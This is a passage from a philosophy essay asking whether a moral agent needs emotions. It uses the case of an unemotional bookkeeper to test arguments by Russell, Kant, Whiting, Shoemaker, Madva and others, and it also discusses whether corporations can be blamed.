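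Bentham's method works best for wrongs that cause suffering or loss, and using it would probably not have revealed the wrong in the loan officer case. An unemotional agent would therefore probably discover some kinds of wrong later than other people, or never. But very few people ever discover a new kind of wrong. Most of Carmita Wood's coworkers had a full range of emotions but no concept of sexual harassment, and they were still moral agents.

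## Motivation and self-correction without moral feeling

Seeing that something is wrong doesn't always stop people from doing it. Suppose Ines's brother asks the bookkeeper whether her bakery can afford a new oven, and the bookkeeper, wanting to answer accurately, tells him how much she owes. Ines finds out and is furious. Most people in the bookkeeper's position would feel ashamed, and would feel ashamed again when the brother called a month later. The second feeling is useful because it comes just when they might repeat the mistake. The bookkeeper feels nothing either time. If a moral agent must be able to correct itself, and correction depends on feelings like these, then he is not a moral agent, however well he recognises other people and notices wrongs.

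Russell (2004), in *Responsibility and the Condition of Moral Sense*, argues that self-control in moral matters depends on moral feelings. His opponents accept Strawson's view of holding someone responsible, but they explain being responsible by reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise reasons and adjust one's conduct to them. Russell and his opponents disagree about whether a responsible agent needs anything more than this ability.

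### What a responsible agent must be able to do

Wallace thinks an agent who can't hold anybody responsible can still be responsible, as long as the agent can grasp moral reasons and act on them. His example is Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, whom he takes to have no human emotions.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more. An agent must recognise reasons in a regular pattern, but need only sometimes act on them. Because a manipulator could have implanted this ability, the agent must also have made it their own, in three steps that normally begin in childhood. First, a child comes to see that her choices affect the world. Second, she comes to see herself as a fair target of reactive attitudes for some of what she does. Third, she bases both beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way, which she would not be doing if somebody had implanted them.

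Russell doubts that these steps solve the problem of manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza don't explain what makes a history appropriate, and the manipulated agent bothers people because he had no control over how he got his dispositions, which is also true of anyone with a normal upbringing. Russell would still keep the requirement that agents see themselves as fair targets, but on other grounds. He thinks it excludes anyone who can't have reactive attitudes. That isn't obvious, because the bookkeeper knows what he told the brother and can believe that Ines's anger at him is fair. The requirement excludes him only if believing this requires being able to feel such anger.

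Ishtiyaque Haji denies that responsible agents need the capacity to hold anyone responsible. He thinks an agent could lack this capacity and still have all the freedom, knowledge and authenticity that responsibility requires.

Russell disagrees with Haji and Wallace. He thinks nobody can be responsible without being able to hold herself and others responsible, and he calls this the condition of symmetry. If holding people responsible requires moral sentiments, as Strawson's followers think, then a responsible agent must be able to feel and understand those sentiments. Russell calls this the condition of moral sense.

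Someone can accept symmetry but reject the condition of moral sense by denying that holding people responsible requires any sentiment. Russell says in a note that symmetry should hold even then, because a person who can't effectively praise and blame himself has only a shallow understanding of morality. The bookkeeper could satisfy that version, since he told Ines she owed him an apology for shouting and can conclude that he owes her one for talking to her brother.

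### Jill and Jack

Russell supports the condition of moral sense by comparing two people. One of them, Jill, has never felt fear, unlike a brave person who has mastered it. She is highly intelligent, can say which situations are dangerous, and can predict how other people will react to them, but she doesn't know what it is like to be afraid. Russell calls her understanding "external". Fear draws most people's attention to a rotten floorboard or a speeding car, but nothing stands out to Jill in this way. He doesn't think she is stupid or out of touch with reality. Other people can discuss danger with her and can hope to find another way to get her to avoid it. But they would be unwise to forget that nothing frightens her, since this limits how well she recognises and responds to danger.

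Jack is in the same condition with respect to wrongdoing. He knows the moral rules, can follow them, and can predict the consequences of breaking them, but he feels nothing when he or anyone else does break them. An ordinary person sometimes rejects other people's resentment because she thinks she did nothing wrong. According to Russell, Jack can neither accept nor reject resentment in this sense, because he could never have come to share it. He can only mimic guilt and indignation, or pretend to feel them.

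Russell gives two reasons to think that this affects Jack's self-control as well as his inner life. First, Jack had to learn moral rules without the emotions that normally help children learn them, which must have limited what he learned or at least changed it. Children normally learn these rules while they are also learning to take other people's reactions to heart when they break them, and Russell cites the psychologist William Damon, who thinks that shame and guilt motivate children to pay close attention to moral events.

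Shame may have had a similar role in human evolution. *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* (Kauppinen 2022) describes Michael Tomasello's theory that early humans had to find food together, which favoured individuals who resented partners for shirking and felt guilt or shame when they shirked themselves. Shame was useful because it made people reliable. As Kauppinen points out, people are not very good at calculating their long-term interests or at acting on them when tempted, so a feeling that works without calculation helps them greatly. An agent who could keep to a decision unaided would have less need of shame.

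Russell's other reason is that only external sanctions restrain Jack now. He wants to avoid punishment, and to avoid making people angry because angry people treat him badly. When an ordinary person accepts that someone's blame is fair, it troubles her more than its unpleasant consequences would explain, because she accepts the standard she has broken. Her guilt makes her aware of how much that standard matters. Russell calls moral sense a "feedback-loop" for this reason. A person does something, she or somebody else reacts to it, she takes the reaction to heart, and the consideration she neglected becomes more vivid to her. Jack's feedback consists only of what other people might do to him, so if he were sure that nobody would find out about a theft, presumably nothing would correct him.

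### The bookkeeper corrects himself

The argument is convincing about Jack as Russell describes him. But Jack behaves well only because of rewards, punishments and how other people will treat him, which makes him very like the calculating bookkeeper. Russell infers from Jack's lack of moral feeling that his reasons for complying must all be external. On Russell's own account, though, an internal sanction combines accepting a standard with feeling bad about having broken it. Jack does neither, but Russell's inference overlooks agents like the conscientious bookkeeper, who accepts the standard without the bad feeling.

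When Ines complains, he considers whether she is right and decides that the debts were hers to disclose. He asks himself how he came to overlook this, and realises that he had thought only about whether his answer was accurate. He apologises, checks whether he has done the same to any other client, and resolves not to discuss anyone's affairs with relatives unless the client has agreed in writing. When the brother rings again, the bookkeeper tells him to ask Ines. This is a feedback loop too, and it depends on a standard he accepts, not on fear of losing a client. (Airlines investigate near misses in much the same way, and don't rely on the pilots feeling terrible.)

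The bookkeeper's method is worse than guilt in some respects. Someone who felt guilt might have been uneasy as soon as he put the phone down, before Ines knew anything about it, whereas the bookkeeper has to decide to review his calls. People also want to be rid of guilt because it is unpleasant, and without it he might put off apologising for weeks because other things seemed more urgent. But guilt leads some people to avoid those they have wronged or to play down what they did, and he has no such reason to do either. It isn't obvious which method corrects more mistakes.

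Russell would probably reply that the bookkeeper doesn't fully accept the standard. He says that fully appreciating a moral consideration just is being able to apply it to oneself and others and to feel the appropriate way when someone violates it. An agent who can't do this, he says, "does not really get it". If this is a definition of full appreciation, it assumes what the argument was supposed to show. If it is a claim about what unfeeling agents will fail to notice or do, it depends on how they actually behave, and Jack's behaviour isn't a good guide to the bookkeeper's. Russell also says his account is consistent with Antony Duff's view of psychopaths. But Duff thinks psychopaths lack practical understanding, an ability to care about some moral values, and the bookkeeper does care about them, in the sense of having a standing concern.

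### Impaired or exempt?

Russell's conclusion is weaker than the global claim. He says that Jack's self-control in moral matters is significantly impaired, that Jack is not a full participant in moral life, and that it would be unfair to treat such people as fully responsible. But he also warns against classing Jack with infants and animals, who cannot participate at all. The comparison with Jill also suggests that Jack doesn't belong with them. If Jill leaves a pan of oil on the heat and goes to bed, her fearlessness helps to explain the mistake and may partly excuse it. But she knew that oil catches fire, and she has been careless in a way that a baby can't be.

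There is some tension in Russell's position, because his condition of moral sense applies to every responsible agent, but his argument for it is about how well people recognise and act on moral reasons without moral sense. The tension disappears if "responsible" means "fully responsible", as it often seems to in the paper. Jack could then be partly responsible for what he does, like a fourteen-year-old, who is a moral agent to some extent.

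A defender of the global claim would therefore have to show that Jack's impairment leaves him without even the minimum that moral agency requires, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's warning about infants. They would also have to show that every other agent without moral feeling lacks that minimum, including agents who never had the human kind of self-control that such feeling supports.

In *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, Russell (2011) imagines a planet of Vulcans like Mr Spock. By Wallace's standard they would all be responsible, yet none could hold anyone responsible. Russell doubts that this is possible. He argues that emotions give moral considerations their salience and weight, so these Vulcans would have a "shallow and thin appreciation" of moral reasons and would not be motivated to respond to them as humans are. He also thinks it significant that the example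 comes from science fiction and resembles no human society.

Most of the case for requiring emotion concerns what would happen to human moral capacities, "as we actually find them", if humans lost the emotions that normally go with them. A horse that loses a leg can barely walk, but snakes move without legs, and an agent that never had emotions might similarly manage without them. Such an agent could be motivated differently from humans without being less motivated. Both sides already accept that all known moral agents have emotions, so the fact that nobody has met an unemotional one, such as a Vulcan, doesn't show that emotion is necessary.

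### Kant on duty and respect

Russell describes Wallace's account of self-control as Kantian, and Kant does seem at first to be on the unemotional agent's side. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. If the merchant does this only because it is good for business, as the calculating bookkeeper would, his honesty has no moral worth. Kant then describes a friend of humanity who helps people because he enjoys making them happy. Kant thinks this conduct deserves praise but has no true moral worth either. When the man's own grief extinguishes his sympathy for others and he still helps somebody, solely because it is his duty, his action has moral worth for the first time. Kant adds a man who has always been cold and indifferent to other people's sufferings but still helps them from duty, and rates this man's character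 above that of someone who is merely good-natured.

The cold man resembles the conscientious bookkeeper, but he lacks sympathy, not all feeling. Kant says that to act from duty is to act from respect for the moral law, and that respect is a feeling. He anticipates the objection that he is hiding behind an obscure feeling, and answers that a person's own reason produces respect, whereas outside influences produce every feeling that amounts to inclination or fear.

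In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant explains how the moral law influences what people do. All human inclinations rest on feeling, so when the law forbids something a person wants, it causes him pain. It also humiliates him, because he tends to treat his wishes as laws and now has to admit that they aren't. But being humbled by the law also leads him to respect it. This feeling of respect weakens the inclinations that opposed the law, so the law has more influence on what he does.

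In this account the feeling always depends on the law, and its only role is as a motive. People don't use it to find out which actions are right, and the law's authority doesn't rest on it. Kant even says that if someone does the right thing only by means of a feeling that had to be there already, his action conforms to the law but isn't moral.

Kant's readers disagree about whether respect motivates people because it is a feeling. Kolomý, in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, thinks that it does, but acknowledges that many scholars disagree, some of whom hold that the moral law determines the will directly and that the feeling is only a by-product. He quotes lectures from the mid-1770s in which Kant says that someone who merely judges an action to be good is "still very far from doing this action", and that moral feeling is what gets him to do it. Kolomý also argues that Kant wouldn't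 have discussed a mere by-product at such length. This argument is weaker, because Kant found it astonishing that a mere idea could affect feeling at all, which would have been reason enough to discuss it. Some of Kant's wording also favours the other side, as when he says that respect isn't a motive to morality but "morality itself subjectively considered as a motive".

Kant later made a stronger claim about moral feeling. He said that nobody can have a duty to acquire it, because a person needs it to become conscious of obligation. He thought that no human being entirely lacks it, and that anyone who did would be morally dead, no different from an animal. According to Kolomý, moral feeling in these later writings is ultimately the same as respect. So Kant held something very close to the global claim, at least about human beings.

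He did not hold it about all rational beings. God's will, or any holy will, necessarily agrees with the moral law, so nothing has to constrain it. In the *Groundwork* he says that "ought" is out of place for such a will. He says in the *Critique* that we can't attribute respect for the law to a supreme being, or to any being free from sensibility, because such a being has no feelings or inclinations for the law to overcome. (It is hard to reconcile this with the lecture that Chalmers quotes, about rational beings whom nothing would move.)

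Whether Kant supports the unemotional agent therefore depends on what else the agent lacks. A man with the usual inclinations but no respect for the moral law has nothing to bring him back when they draw him away from his duty. Kant would call him morally dead, and Jack may be such a man. A being with no inclinations doesn't need that respect. The bookkeeper seems closer to this kind of being, since he has no feelings and Kant thinks that all inclinations rest on feeling. But his will isn't holy, because he can fail to do what he ought to do even though no inclination tempts him. He disclosed Ines's debts, and he might do something worse if he gave too much weight to finishing her accounts by Friday.

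Kant doesn't seem to have allowed for such an agent. He thought that every created being depends on other things for its satisfaction, and so can never be entirely free of desires and inclinations. He might say that the bookkeeper's goal of finishing by Friday is an inclination, and that the bookkeeper must therefore feel something. But Kant held that finite beings need respect because their inclinations resist the moral law. If the bookkeeper goes wrong only through inattention or bad priorities, that explanation doesn't apply to him, and a written checklist might correct his mistakes better than humiliation would.

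### Does moral judgement motivate by itself?

Suppose the bookkeeper says that he ought to tell Ines about the tax change, but the thought doesn't move him at all. Many philosophers would doubt that he meant what he said. These philosophers, called motivational internalists, hold that sincerely judging that one ought to do something consists at least partly in being motivated to do it. The motivation can be weak, and greed or tiredness can outweigh it. Externalists think that a person can make a moral judgement and be entirely unmoved, and that acting on it also requires a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right. They point to amoral people who seem to know what is wrong but not to care. Internalists reply that these people either are only repeating what others call wrong, without making genuine moral judgements, or are motivated very weakly.

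Internalism doesn't by itself imply that moral judgement requires emotion. Some internalists think moral judgements are beliefs that can motivate people on their own. Others agree with Hume that no belief can do this, and conclude that moral judgements are more like desires.

Whiting's *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) argues that both kinds of internalist need emotion anyway. If judging that one ought to help is partly being disposed to help, something about the person must account for that disposition. A glass's microscopic structure disposes it to shatter when struck, and philosophers call that structure the categorical basis of the disposition. Whiting asks what plays this role in a person who is disposed to help when she sees that someone is injured.

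Whiting looks for the basis of the disposition to help by elimination. The disposition can't be its own basis, because nothing explains itself. A desire to help can't be the basis either, since on the usual theory it just is a disposition to do whatever one believes will help. Seeing that someone is injured triggers the disposition, as a blow breaks a fragile glass, but a psychopath can see the injury and not be disposed to help. Nor can the basis be an innate code of moral beliefs, which some psychologists think humans have, because for an internalist those beliefs would be further dispositions. Whiting concludes that emotion is the only plausible candidate left, and that most people are disposed to help because seeing someone injured distresses them.

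He cites introspection as evidence, since people often notice that they want to get away from a smell because it disgusts them. He also cites brain-injured patients who feel little and have trouble choosing what to do. His view allows for calm moral judgements. Someone can think she ought to give to charity while feeling nothing in particular, provided she would feel distress if she saw people in hardship. He thinks externalists need emotion too, because they still have to explain why people are disposed to act on their moral judgements.

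If Whiting's argument applied to every possible agent, it would establish the global claim. For an internalist, the bookkeeper would make no moral judgements, and for an externalist he would make them without being disposed to act on them. Either way, he couldn't act for moral reasons. But Whiting is looking for a psychological explanation of human behaviour, and one of his points allows for agents who work differently. To show that a disposition is distinct from its basis, he notes that some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. Similarly, two agents might both be disposed to help the injured, one because injuries distress her and the other because of something that involves no feeling.

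Even in the human case, distress can't be the present basis of the calm person's disposition to give, because she isn't distressed now. A glass, by contrast, has its microscopic structure all the time, including when it is in the cupboard. She does have a tendency to become distressed at the sight of hardship, but that is another disposition and needs its own basis. Distress also doesn't lead to helping by itself, since some people who can't bear the sight of blood fetch a bandage and others leave the room. Whiting accepts that whether an emotion disposes someone to act depends on other facts about her psychology. It seems, then, that lasting features of a person that she doesn't feel must partly explain why she helps, even when she also feels distress.

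Those features might play the same role in an agent who has no feelings. An externalist could say that the bookkeeper believes he ought to tell Ines about the tax change and also desires to do what he ought. An internalist could say that the desire is part of the judgement. Whiting accepts a theory on which to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about, and such a disposition doesn't have to be felt. He does say that desiring to do something feels like being moved to do it, but he offers this as his reason for accepting the theory, and he bases it on how desire feels to human beings.

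Whiting would object that an unfelt desire only restates the disposition that needed explaining. That is true, and a complete account of the bookkeeper would have to explain what about him makes him want to treat his clients properly. But we can know that he acted for a moral reason without knowing the basis of his desire, just as people can know that a glass is fragile without knowing its molecular structure. He told Ines about the tax change because it would cost her money and she had a right to know.

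A defender of the global claim might answer that a disposition with no feeling behind it is just a mechanism. A thermostat is disposed to turn the heating on at 18 degrees, and nobody thinks it wants the room to be warm. The bookkeeper has no feelings either, but he differs from a thermostat in many other ways. If Ines didn't answer the phone, he would write to her. He would wait until tomorrow if another client faced a fine tonight, and he would stop telling her about tax changes if she said she preferred to hear about them from her lawyer. He can also explain why it matters that she knows. If all this isn't enough for him to want her to know, the defender has to say what a feeling would add besides the motivation to tell her, which he already has.

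## Holding and being held responsible without emotion

The bookkeeper shares an office with Marek, an accountant, and for nine years each has looked after the other's clients during holidays and illness. While the bookkeeper is in hospital, Marek falsely tells six of the bookkeeper's clients that the bookkeeper is retiring, and signs them up as his own. The bookkeeper hears about it from Ines, whom Marek also rang. He isn't angry or hurt. He writes Marek a letter calling this a lie and a breach of trust, asks him to tell the clients the truth, and starts looking for another office.

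Under Russell's symmetry condition, nobody can be responsible without being able to hold people responsible. If the condition is right, it matters whether the bookkeeper has just held Marek responsible or has only performed the outward actions of doing so.

### Blame without anger

Philosophers who think that blame is an emotion would say that the bookkeeper hasn't blamed Marek, though they disagree about which emotion it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), Wallace has in mind resentment, indignation and guilt, while others allow anger in general, contempt or disappointment. On Wallace's view, people hold someone responsible if they either feel one of these emotions or judge that it would be appropriate, and only blame requires the feeling. The bookkeeper can judge that resentment would be appropriate, so even if he can't blame Marek, he can hold him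 responsible, which is all that symmetry requires.

Theorists who think blame requires emotion have a good reason to think it takes more than a judgement. A burglar can recognise that his partner has done something wicked and, instead of blaming her, admire how coolly she did it. Gary Watson objects that if blame were only a judgement, people who blame would be "moral clerks", recording faults from a detached standpoint. That description may seem to fit the bookkeeper, but this bookkeeper has also protested and is moving out. Two well-known theories hold that blame requires something in addition to the judgement, but that this need not be an emotion.

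George Sher thinks that blame involves a desire as well as a belief. To blame Marek is to believe that he acted wrongly and to wish that he hadn't, out of a commitment to morality and not just because of the loss of six clients. Sher points out that we can blame Nero for burning Rome without being angry with him. (Wallace would answer that we judge Nero blameworthy but don't blame him.) If desires needn't be felt, the bookkeeper can have the one Sher describes. Sher also thinks that the belief and the desire explain why people who blame tend to get angry, to reprimand and to seek apologies. The bookkeeper tends to reprimand and to seek apologies, but he doesn't get angry. That could mean he doesn't fully blame anyone, since Chislenko notes that Sher sometimes treats blame as consisting partly of these dispositions, including the emotional ones.

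Angela Smith objects that a mother whose son has committed a crime may believe he acted wrongly and wish he hadn't, yet not blame him. Those who think blame is an emotion will say she doesn't blame him because she isn't angry. But she may also have no wish to reproach him and may go on treating him exactly as before, so the example doesn't show that blame requires anger.

T. M. Scanlon would point to the office move as a sign of blame. He thinks that wrongdoing can impair a relationship, and that to blame someone is to revise one's attitudes and intentions towards him because of it. The bookkeeper no longer leaves files where Marek can read them, won't cover for him in August, and no longer confides in him. Wallace objects that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame", and Susan Wolf describes a hot-headed, loving family who are furious with each other without any damage to the relationship.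 The bookkeeper, by contrast, ends his relationship with Marek without anger. It would be odd to insist that only one of these cases involves blame.

In *Blame's Topography*, Reis-Dennis (2025) offers a way to resolve the dispute by arguing that "blame" covers several reactions, each appropriate under different conditions, which general theories of blame tend to conflate. He describes resentment as a response to a balance that the wrongdoer has upset by raising himself and lowering his victim, and says it includes a drive to restore that balance. The bookkeeper wants the clients to learn the truth, which would restore his own standing, but has no urge to lower Marek's. Portmore, in *Self-Blame, Non-Moral Blame, and Blame for the Non-Agential*, likewise says that blame can be passionate or dispassionate. If they are right, the bookkeeper has some kinds of blame and not others, and a defender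 of the global claim has to explain why a moral agent needs the kinds he lacks.

One explanation might be that only emotional blame has any force. In Miranda Fricker's paradigm of blame, quoted by Chislenko, a wronged person lets the wrongdoer know it "with feeling". Marek might shrug off a letter from someone he knows can't be upset. Hieronymi doubts that the force comes from the upset, because someone else's unpleasant disturbance seems less serious than the judgement that one has shown ill will. Wallace replies that the emotion changes what the judgement means. That may be true when people expect anger, because its absence can suggest that the wronged person doesn't much mind. But Marek has worked beside the bookkeeper for nine years and won't read the lack of anger that way, and he may well mind losing the good opinion of a man who doesn't exaggerate.

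### Living without resentment

Some philosophers recommend giving up resentment, and the ideal person they describe might be an unemotional agent. The oldest candidate is the Stoic sage, who is free of the passions. The Stoics grouped the passions into desire, fear, pleasure and distress, and thought each involved a mistake about what is good or bad. A sage wouldn't resent Marek, because he wouldn't regard the loss of six clients as a real evil.

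However, the Stoics allowed the sage joy, wish and caution, the healthy counterparts of pleasure, desire and fear. Joy is reasonable elation, and wish includes goodwill, which means wanting good things for another person for her own sake. The sage is therefore unemotional if "emotion" means a passion, but he has emotions if it means any affective response, which is the meaning the global claim needs.

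Distress is the exception because it has no healthy counterpart. The sage therefore feels no remorse, but he also never does wrong. Ordinary people do, which caused the Stoics some trouble. They had to explain a story in which Alcibiades weeps when Socrates convinces him that he has no virtue. His distress can't be a mistake about what is bad, since the Stoics agreed that lacking virtue is bad. The sage is thus a poor model for an agent like the bookkeeper, who sometimes does wrong and has to put it right.

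Derk Pereboom gives up anger for a different reason. He doesn't think people have the kind of control over their actions that would make them deserve to suffer for what they do, so he rejects resentment and indignation insofar as these emotions presuppose that people have it. He recommends disappointment, sadness and concern for the wrongdoer instead, and sorrow and regret in place of guilt. On his account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups with theories of blame as moral protest, we should blame people to encourage reform and reconciliation, not to give them what they deserve. A follower of Pereboom could have written the bookkeeper's letter almost word for word. But she would have been sad when she wrote it, and on Pereboom's view her sadness would convey to Marek that something had gone badly wrong between them.

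Tamler Sommers, in *The Objective Attitude* (2007), defends the outlook that Strawson thought people could take only for a while. He argues that it is less bleak than Strawson claimed, because parts of the attitudes that supposedly conflict with it, such as love, can survive in it. He also thinks that a person's commitment to the attitudes that presuppose responsibility can fade gradually, often without her noticing. He describes someone who has stopped regarding people as deserving blame but still loves some of them. Such a person is in one respect further from Rietti's moral agent than the bookkeeper is, because the bookkeeper still thinks that Marek is responsible.

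All of these people still have some emotions. Like Strawson's saint, they show at most that a moral agent can do without resentment, or perhaps without any hostile feeling. Their remaining emotions may play the role that the missing ones play in other people.

### What blame asks for

In the reverse case, Marek is in hospital, and the bookkeeper tells the lie and takes the clients because he wants the income and gives too little weight to what it will do to Marek. Marek is furious, but it isn't obvious that there is any point in being furious with somebody who can't feel guilty.

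Many of Strawson's followers think of blame as a message. Beglin, in *Two Strawsonian Strategies for Accounting for Morally Responsible Agency*, traces the idea to Watson, who called the reactive attitudes "forms of communication" that make sense only if the other person can understand them. Resenting a baby is therefore pointless. The bookkeeper meets Watson's condition, because he understands that Marek is demanding the regard owed to a colleague of nine years and knows that he himself failed to show it.

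McKenna requires more of a responsible agent. As Shoemaker (2019) explains in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, McKenna compares moral agents to competent speakers and their actions to remarks in a conversation. On this view, taking the clients meant, roughly, that Marek's trust was worth less than the fees, and Marek's anger is a reply. A responsible agent must know how others will interpret what he does and be ready to account for it. Shoemaker takes this to require emotional capacities, so that "one must be able to resent in order to be aptly resented."

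The step from interpretation to resentment is the doubtful one, since people can understand a language without being able to converse in it, as many readers of Latin do. The bookkeeper knew how his action would look to Marek and can say so. He can also answer Marek, though not in the same tone. He might say that he lied, that he had no excuse, that he has written to the six clients, and that he has paid over the fees he has earned from them. If McKenna thinks this reply doesn't count as part of the conversation, he has to explain what Marek would understand better if the bookkeeper also felt a pang.

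Marek may just want the bookkeeper to feel terrible, as angry people often do. His demand can still make sense even if the bookkeeper can't meet all of it, just as it can make sense for a creditor to sue someone who can pay only nine tenths of a debt. Smith also argues that when a wrongdoer is already reproaching herself and trying to change, her victim may have no reason to blame her further, because her self-reproach shows that she recognises his moral standing. The bookkeeper's letter to the clients shows the same recognition, and he wrote it to his own disadvantage. Remorse is better evidence in one way, since people can pay what they owe just to avoid trouble, but people also fake remorse.

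Marek may end up somewhere between Strawson's two stances. Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, cites Strawson's remarks on parents and therapists, who only half suspend their reactive attitudes. Marek could keep demanding explanations and repayment but stop expecting remorse. The comparison isn't exact, because parents hope the suspension is temporary, and the bookkeeper won't grow out of his condition.

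Carty also describes Shoemaker's view that people are blameworthy because they merit anger, much as jokes are funny because they merit amusement. People with no sense of humour sometimes make very funny remarks, so if the analogy holds, the bookkeeper could merit anger without being able to feel it.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Shoemaker's wider theory divides responsibility into three kinds, each with its own pair of emotional responses. Attributability concerns whether an action expresses someone's character, and its emotions are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns the person's judgement about what they had reason to do, and its emotions are pride and regret. Accountability concerns the person's regard for others, who respond with gratitude or anger. An agent can be responsible in one of these ways but not another, so there may be no single answer to whether the bookkeeper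 is responsible for taking the clients.

He is answerable for it. Shoemaker (2022) explains in *Empathic Control?* that being answerable means being open to demands for one's reasons, and the bookkeeper can say why he did it and why his reasons weren't good enough. Attributability is a little less clear, because Shoemaker understands character in terms of what a person cares about and is committed to, and he thinks caring is partly a matter of emotional ups and downs. If the bookkeeper can't care in that sense, he still has commitments, such as honest dealing, and betraying Marek shows their limits. People could reasonably think less of him for it.

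Accountability is the hard case. Shoemaker says that having regard for people is roughly taking them seriously enough, and he distinguishes several ways to fail at this. A host might leave the music on past midnight although it will keep his neighbour awake. He may dislike her and be glad that she can't sleep. He may see her sleep as a reason to turn the music down but let the fun of the party outweigh it. Or he may be enjoying himself so much that her sleep never strikes him as a reason. Shoemaker thinks that bad judgement explains the first two failures. The last is a failure in how the host perceives his neighbour. Shoemaker argues that if people must have control over whatever they are responsible for, then responsibility for this failure requires a separate kind of control, which he calls empathic control.

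The bookkeeper resembles the host who lets the fun outweigh the neighbour's sleep. He knew that losing clients would hurt Marek but gave this too little weight, though he could have weighed it properly, as he usually does. So he seems accountable for the betrayal, even if he isn't accountable for every lapse. Suppose it had also never occurred to him that Marek, in hospital, might be frightened of losing his livelihood. It may be unfair to be angry with him for missing this if noticing that sort of thing takes affective empathy, but if cognitive empathy is enough, he could have learned to notice.

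Shoemaker might not accept this, since he thinks an agent needs emotional capacities to be a fit target of angry blame. But even if he is right, the bookkeeper lacks only accountability, one of three kinds of responsibility. A defender of the global claim would have to argue that accountability is the only kind that counts, and Shoemaker's theory doesn't support that.

### Madva's objection

Neil Levy argues that moral responsibility doesn't require felt experience. Zombies have none but can do everything we can, including deliberating and controlling themselves. Since our abilities are enough for moral responsibility, zombies can be morally responsible too.

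Madva (2019) replies in *Equal Rights for Zombies?* that this begs the question against Strawson's followers. As Madva understands them, they hold that a responsible agent must be able to have reactive attitudes, and that these are partly feelings. A zombie that shouts "I'll never forgive you" feels no resentment, so it lacks an ability that we have. Madva also thinks it absurd to wholeheartedly praise or blame a being that can feel nothing pleasant or painful in response. This second point also applies to the bookkeeper.

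Madva is right about Levy's argument. If "everything that we can do" includes feeling resentment, zombies can't do it. If it covers only things like deliberation and self-control, a Strawsonian will deny that these are enough for responsibility. Either way, Levy needs a premise that his opponents reject. But this doesn't show that his conclusion is false, and Madva admits that the Strawsonian side relies on intuitions too. A Strawsonian also doesn't have to reject Levy's conclusion, since Wallace counts even Mr Spock as responsible.

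One of the two cases behind Madva's intuitions is Vera, who behaves exactly like other people but gets a warm glow from blame and is stung by praise. Madva thinks that this makes her less responsible when she acts badly. By hypothesis, however, the glow doesn't make her any more likely to seek blame than anyone else, so she has no incentive to misbehave. The glow seems to excuse her because we picture someone who does have such an incentive, and without that picture it is much less clear why it should. Madva also concedes that it is difficult to conceive of Vera at all.

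The other case is more persuasive. Zed is a normal man who has occasional bouts of "inzombia", during which he acts like himself but has no experiences. With tears in his eyes, he tells a close friend how deeply sorry he is. The friend later learns that he was having a bout at the time. Madva thinks the friend may feel cheated and want to have the conversation again, and doubts that Zed apologised at all.

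She probably would feel cheated, but Zed's tears had led her to believe that he was feeling something when he wasn't. The bookkeeper doesn't suggest that he is in anguish when he tells Marek that he was wrong and pays back the fees, so Marek has no such complaint. If Zed had instead spent the bout telling his friend's secrets to her employer, for his usual reasons and with his usual self-control, it is hard to believe that she would let him off on learning that he had felt nothing. Madva can allow for this, because he thinks that responsible agents need only the capacity for feeling, not a particular feeling on each occasion. But Zed has that capacity, so his case can't show that it is necessary.

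Madva also cites a study by Joshua Shepherd about humanoid machines. Participants mostly said that machines without any conscious sensations would lack free will and wouldn't be responsible for acting badly, while conscious ones would be responsible. The unconscious machines lacked sight and hearing as well as pain and emotion, so we can't tell from the participants' answers what people would think of someone who is conscious but has no emotions.

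### Can a company feel guilty?

People already blame some agents that seem to have no feelings. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, many people were furious with BP. Shoemaker, who lived in New Orleans, recalls that they could find no suitable target for their anger. Protesters boycotted BP petrol stations, but BP had sold its stations years before, so the boycott mostly hurt small businesses. He concludes that companies are paradoxical because they can do blameworthy things but aren't fit targets for angry blame. He argues that only a theory with more than one kind of responsibility can resolve this paradox.

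But people may have been frustrated because they couldn't find BP to confront it, rather than because it lacked feeling. Marek, by contrast, knows where the bookkeeper sits and can shout at him across the desk.

To see how a company could be to blame, as distinct from its staff, suppose three directors agree to open a new production line only if it is safe, legal and profitable. One doubts that it is safe, another that it is legal, and the third that it will make money, so each would vote against the line. But if they vote on the three conditions separately, a two-to-one majority finds each condition met, and the line goes ahead although no director wanted it. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that organisations have to decide in something like this way to stay consistent over time, and so come to have views that aren't simply their members' views.

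Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that if companies can have beliefs and intentions of their own, they can also have equivalents of guilt and indignation. They say guilt involves a belief that one is to blame, attention to that blame, sadness and regret, and readiness to make amends and to change, all at least partly for their own sake and not as a strategy. In their example, a competitor accuses an imaginary chemical company, Acme, of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes that the company is responsible. Acme reprimands managers, brings in a consultant, gives money to environmental causes and starts planning the clean-up, and its staff gradually become more careful. It does this because its settled policy is to put right the harm it causes. Later it emerges that the competitor polluted the river and lied about it. Acme withdraws its apologies,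 publishes the evidence and considers how to retaliate. All this can happen even if no employee feels guilty or indignant about the river.

Björnsson and Hess claim only that Acme has the features of these emotions that moral agency requires, whether or not it has the emotions themselves. They argue that the felt quality is unnecessary once something else directs attention and motivates amends. They are less convincing about pain. They suggest that a company changing its values goes through a disruptive conflict that it wants to avoid, and that this can satisfy people's wish to see the guilty suffer. But changing payroll software also causes a company disruption it would rather avoid, and nobody would call that suffering.

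Amy Sepinwall draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that we can blame only those who experience guilt, that guilt requires feelings, and that companies have none (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*). In *The Unemotional Corporation* (2014), she adds that companies can't appreciate what it might feel like to be wronged. Baddorf also thinks that companies can't be accountable, because they aren't conscious. *Zombies Incorporated* describes companies as zombies that only mimic agency, but argues that it can be useful to treat them as responsible anyway, partly as a bluff. All these arguments depend on the premise that blame is fitting only for something that feels, which Björnsson and Hess deny.

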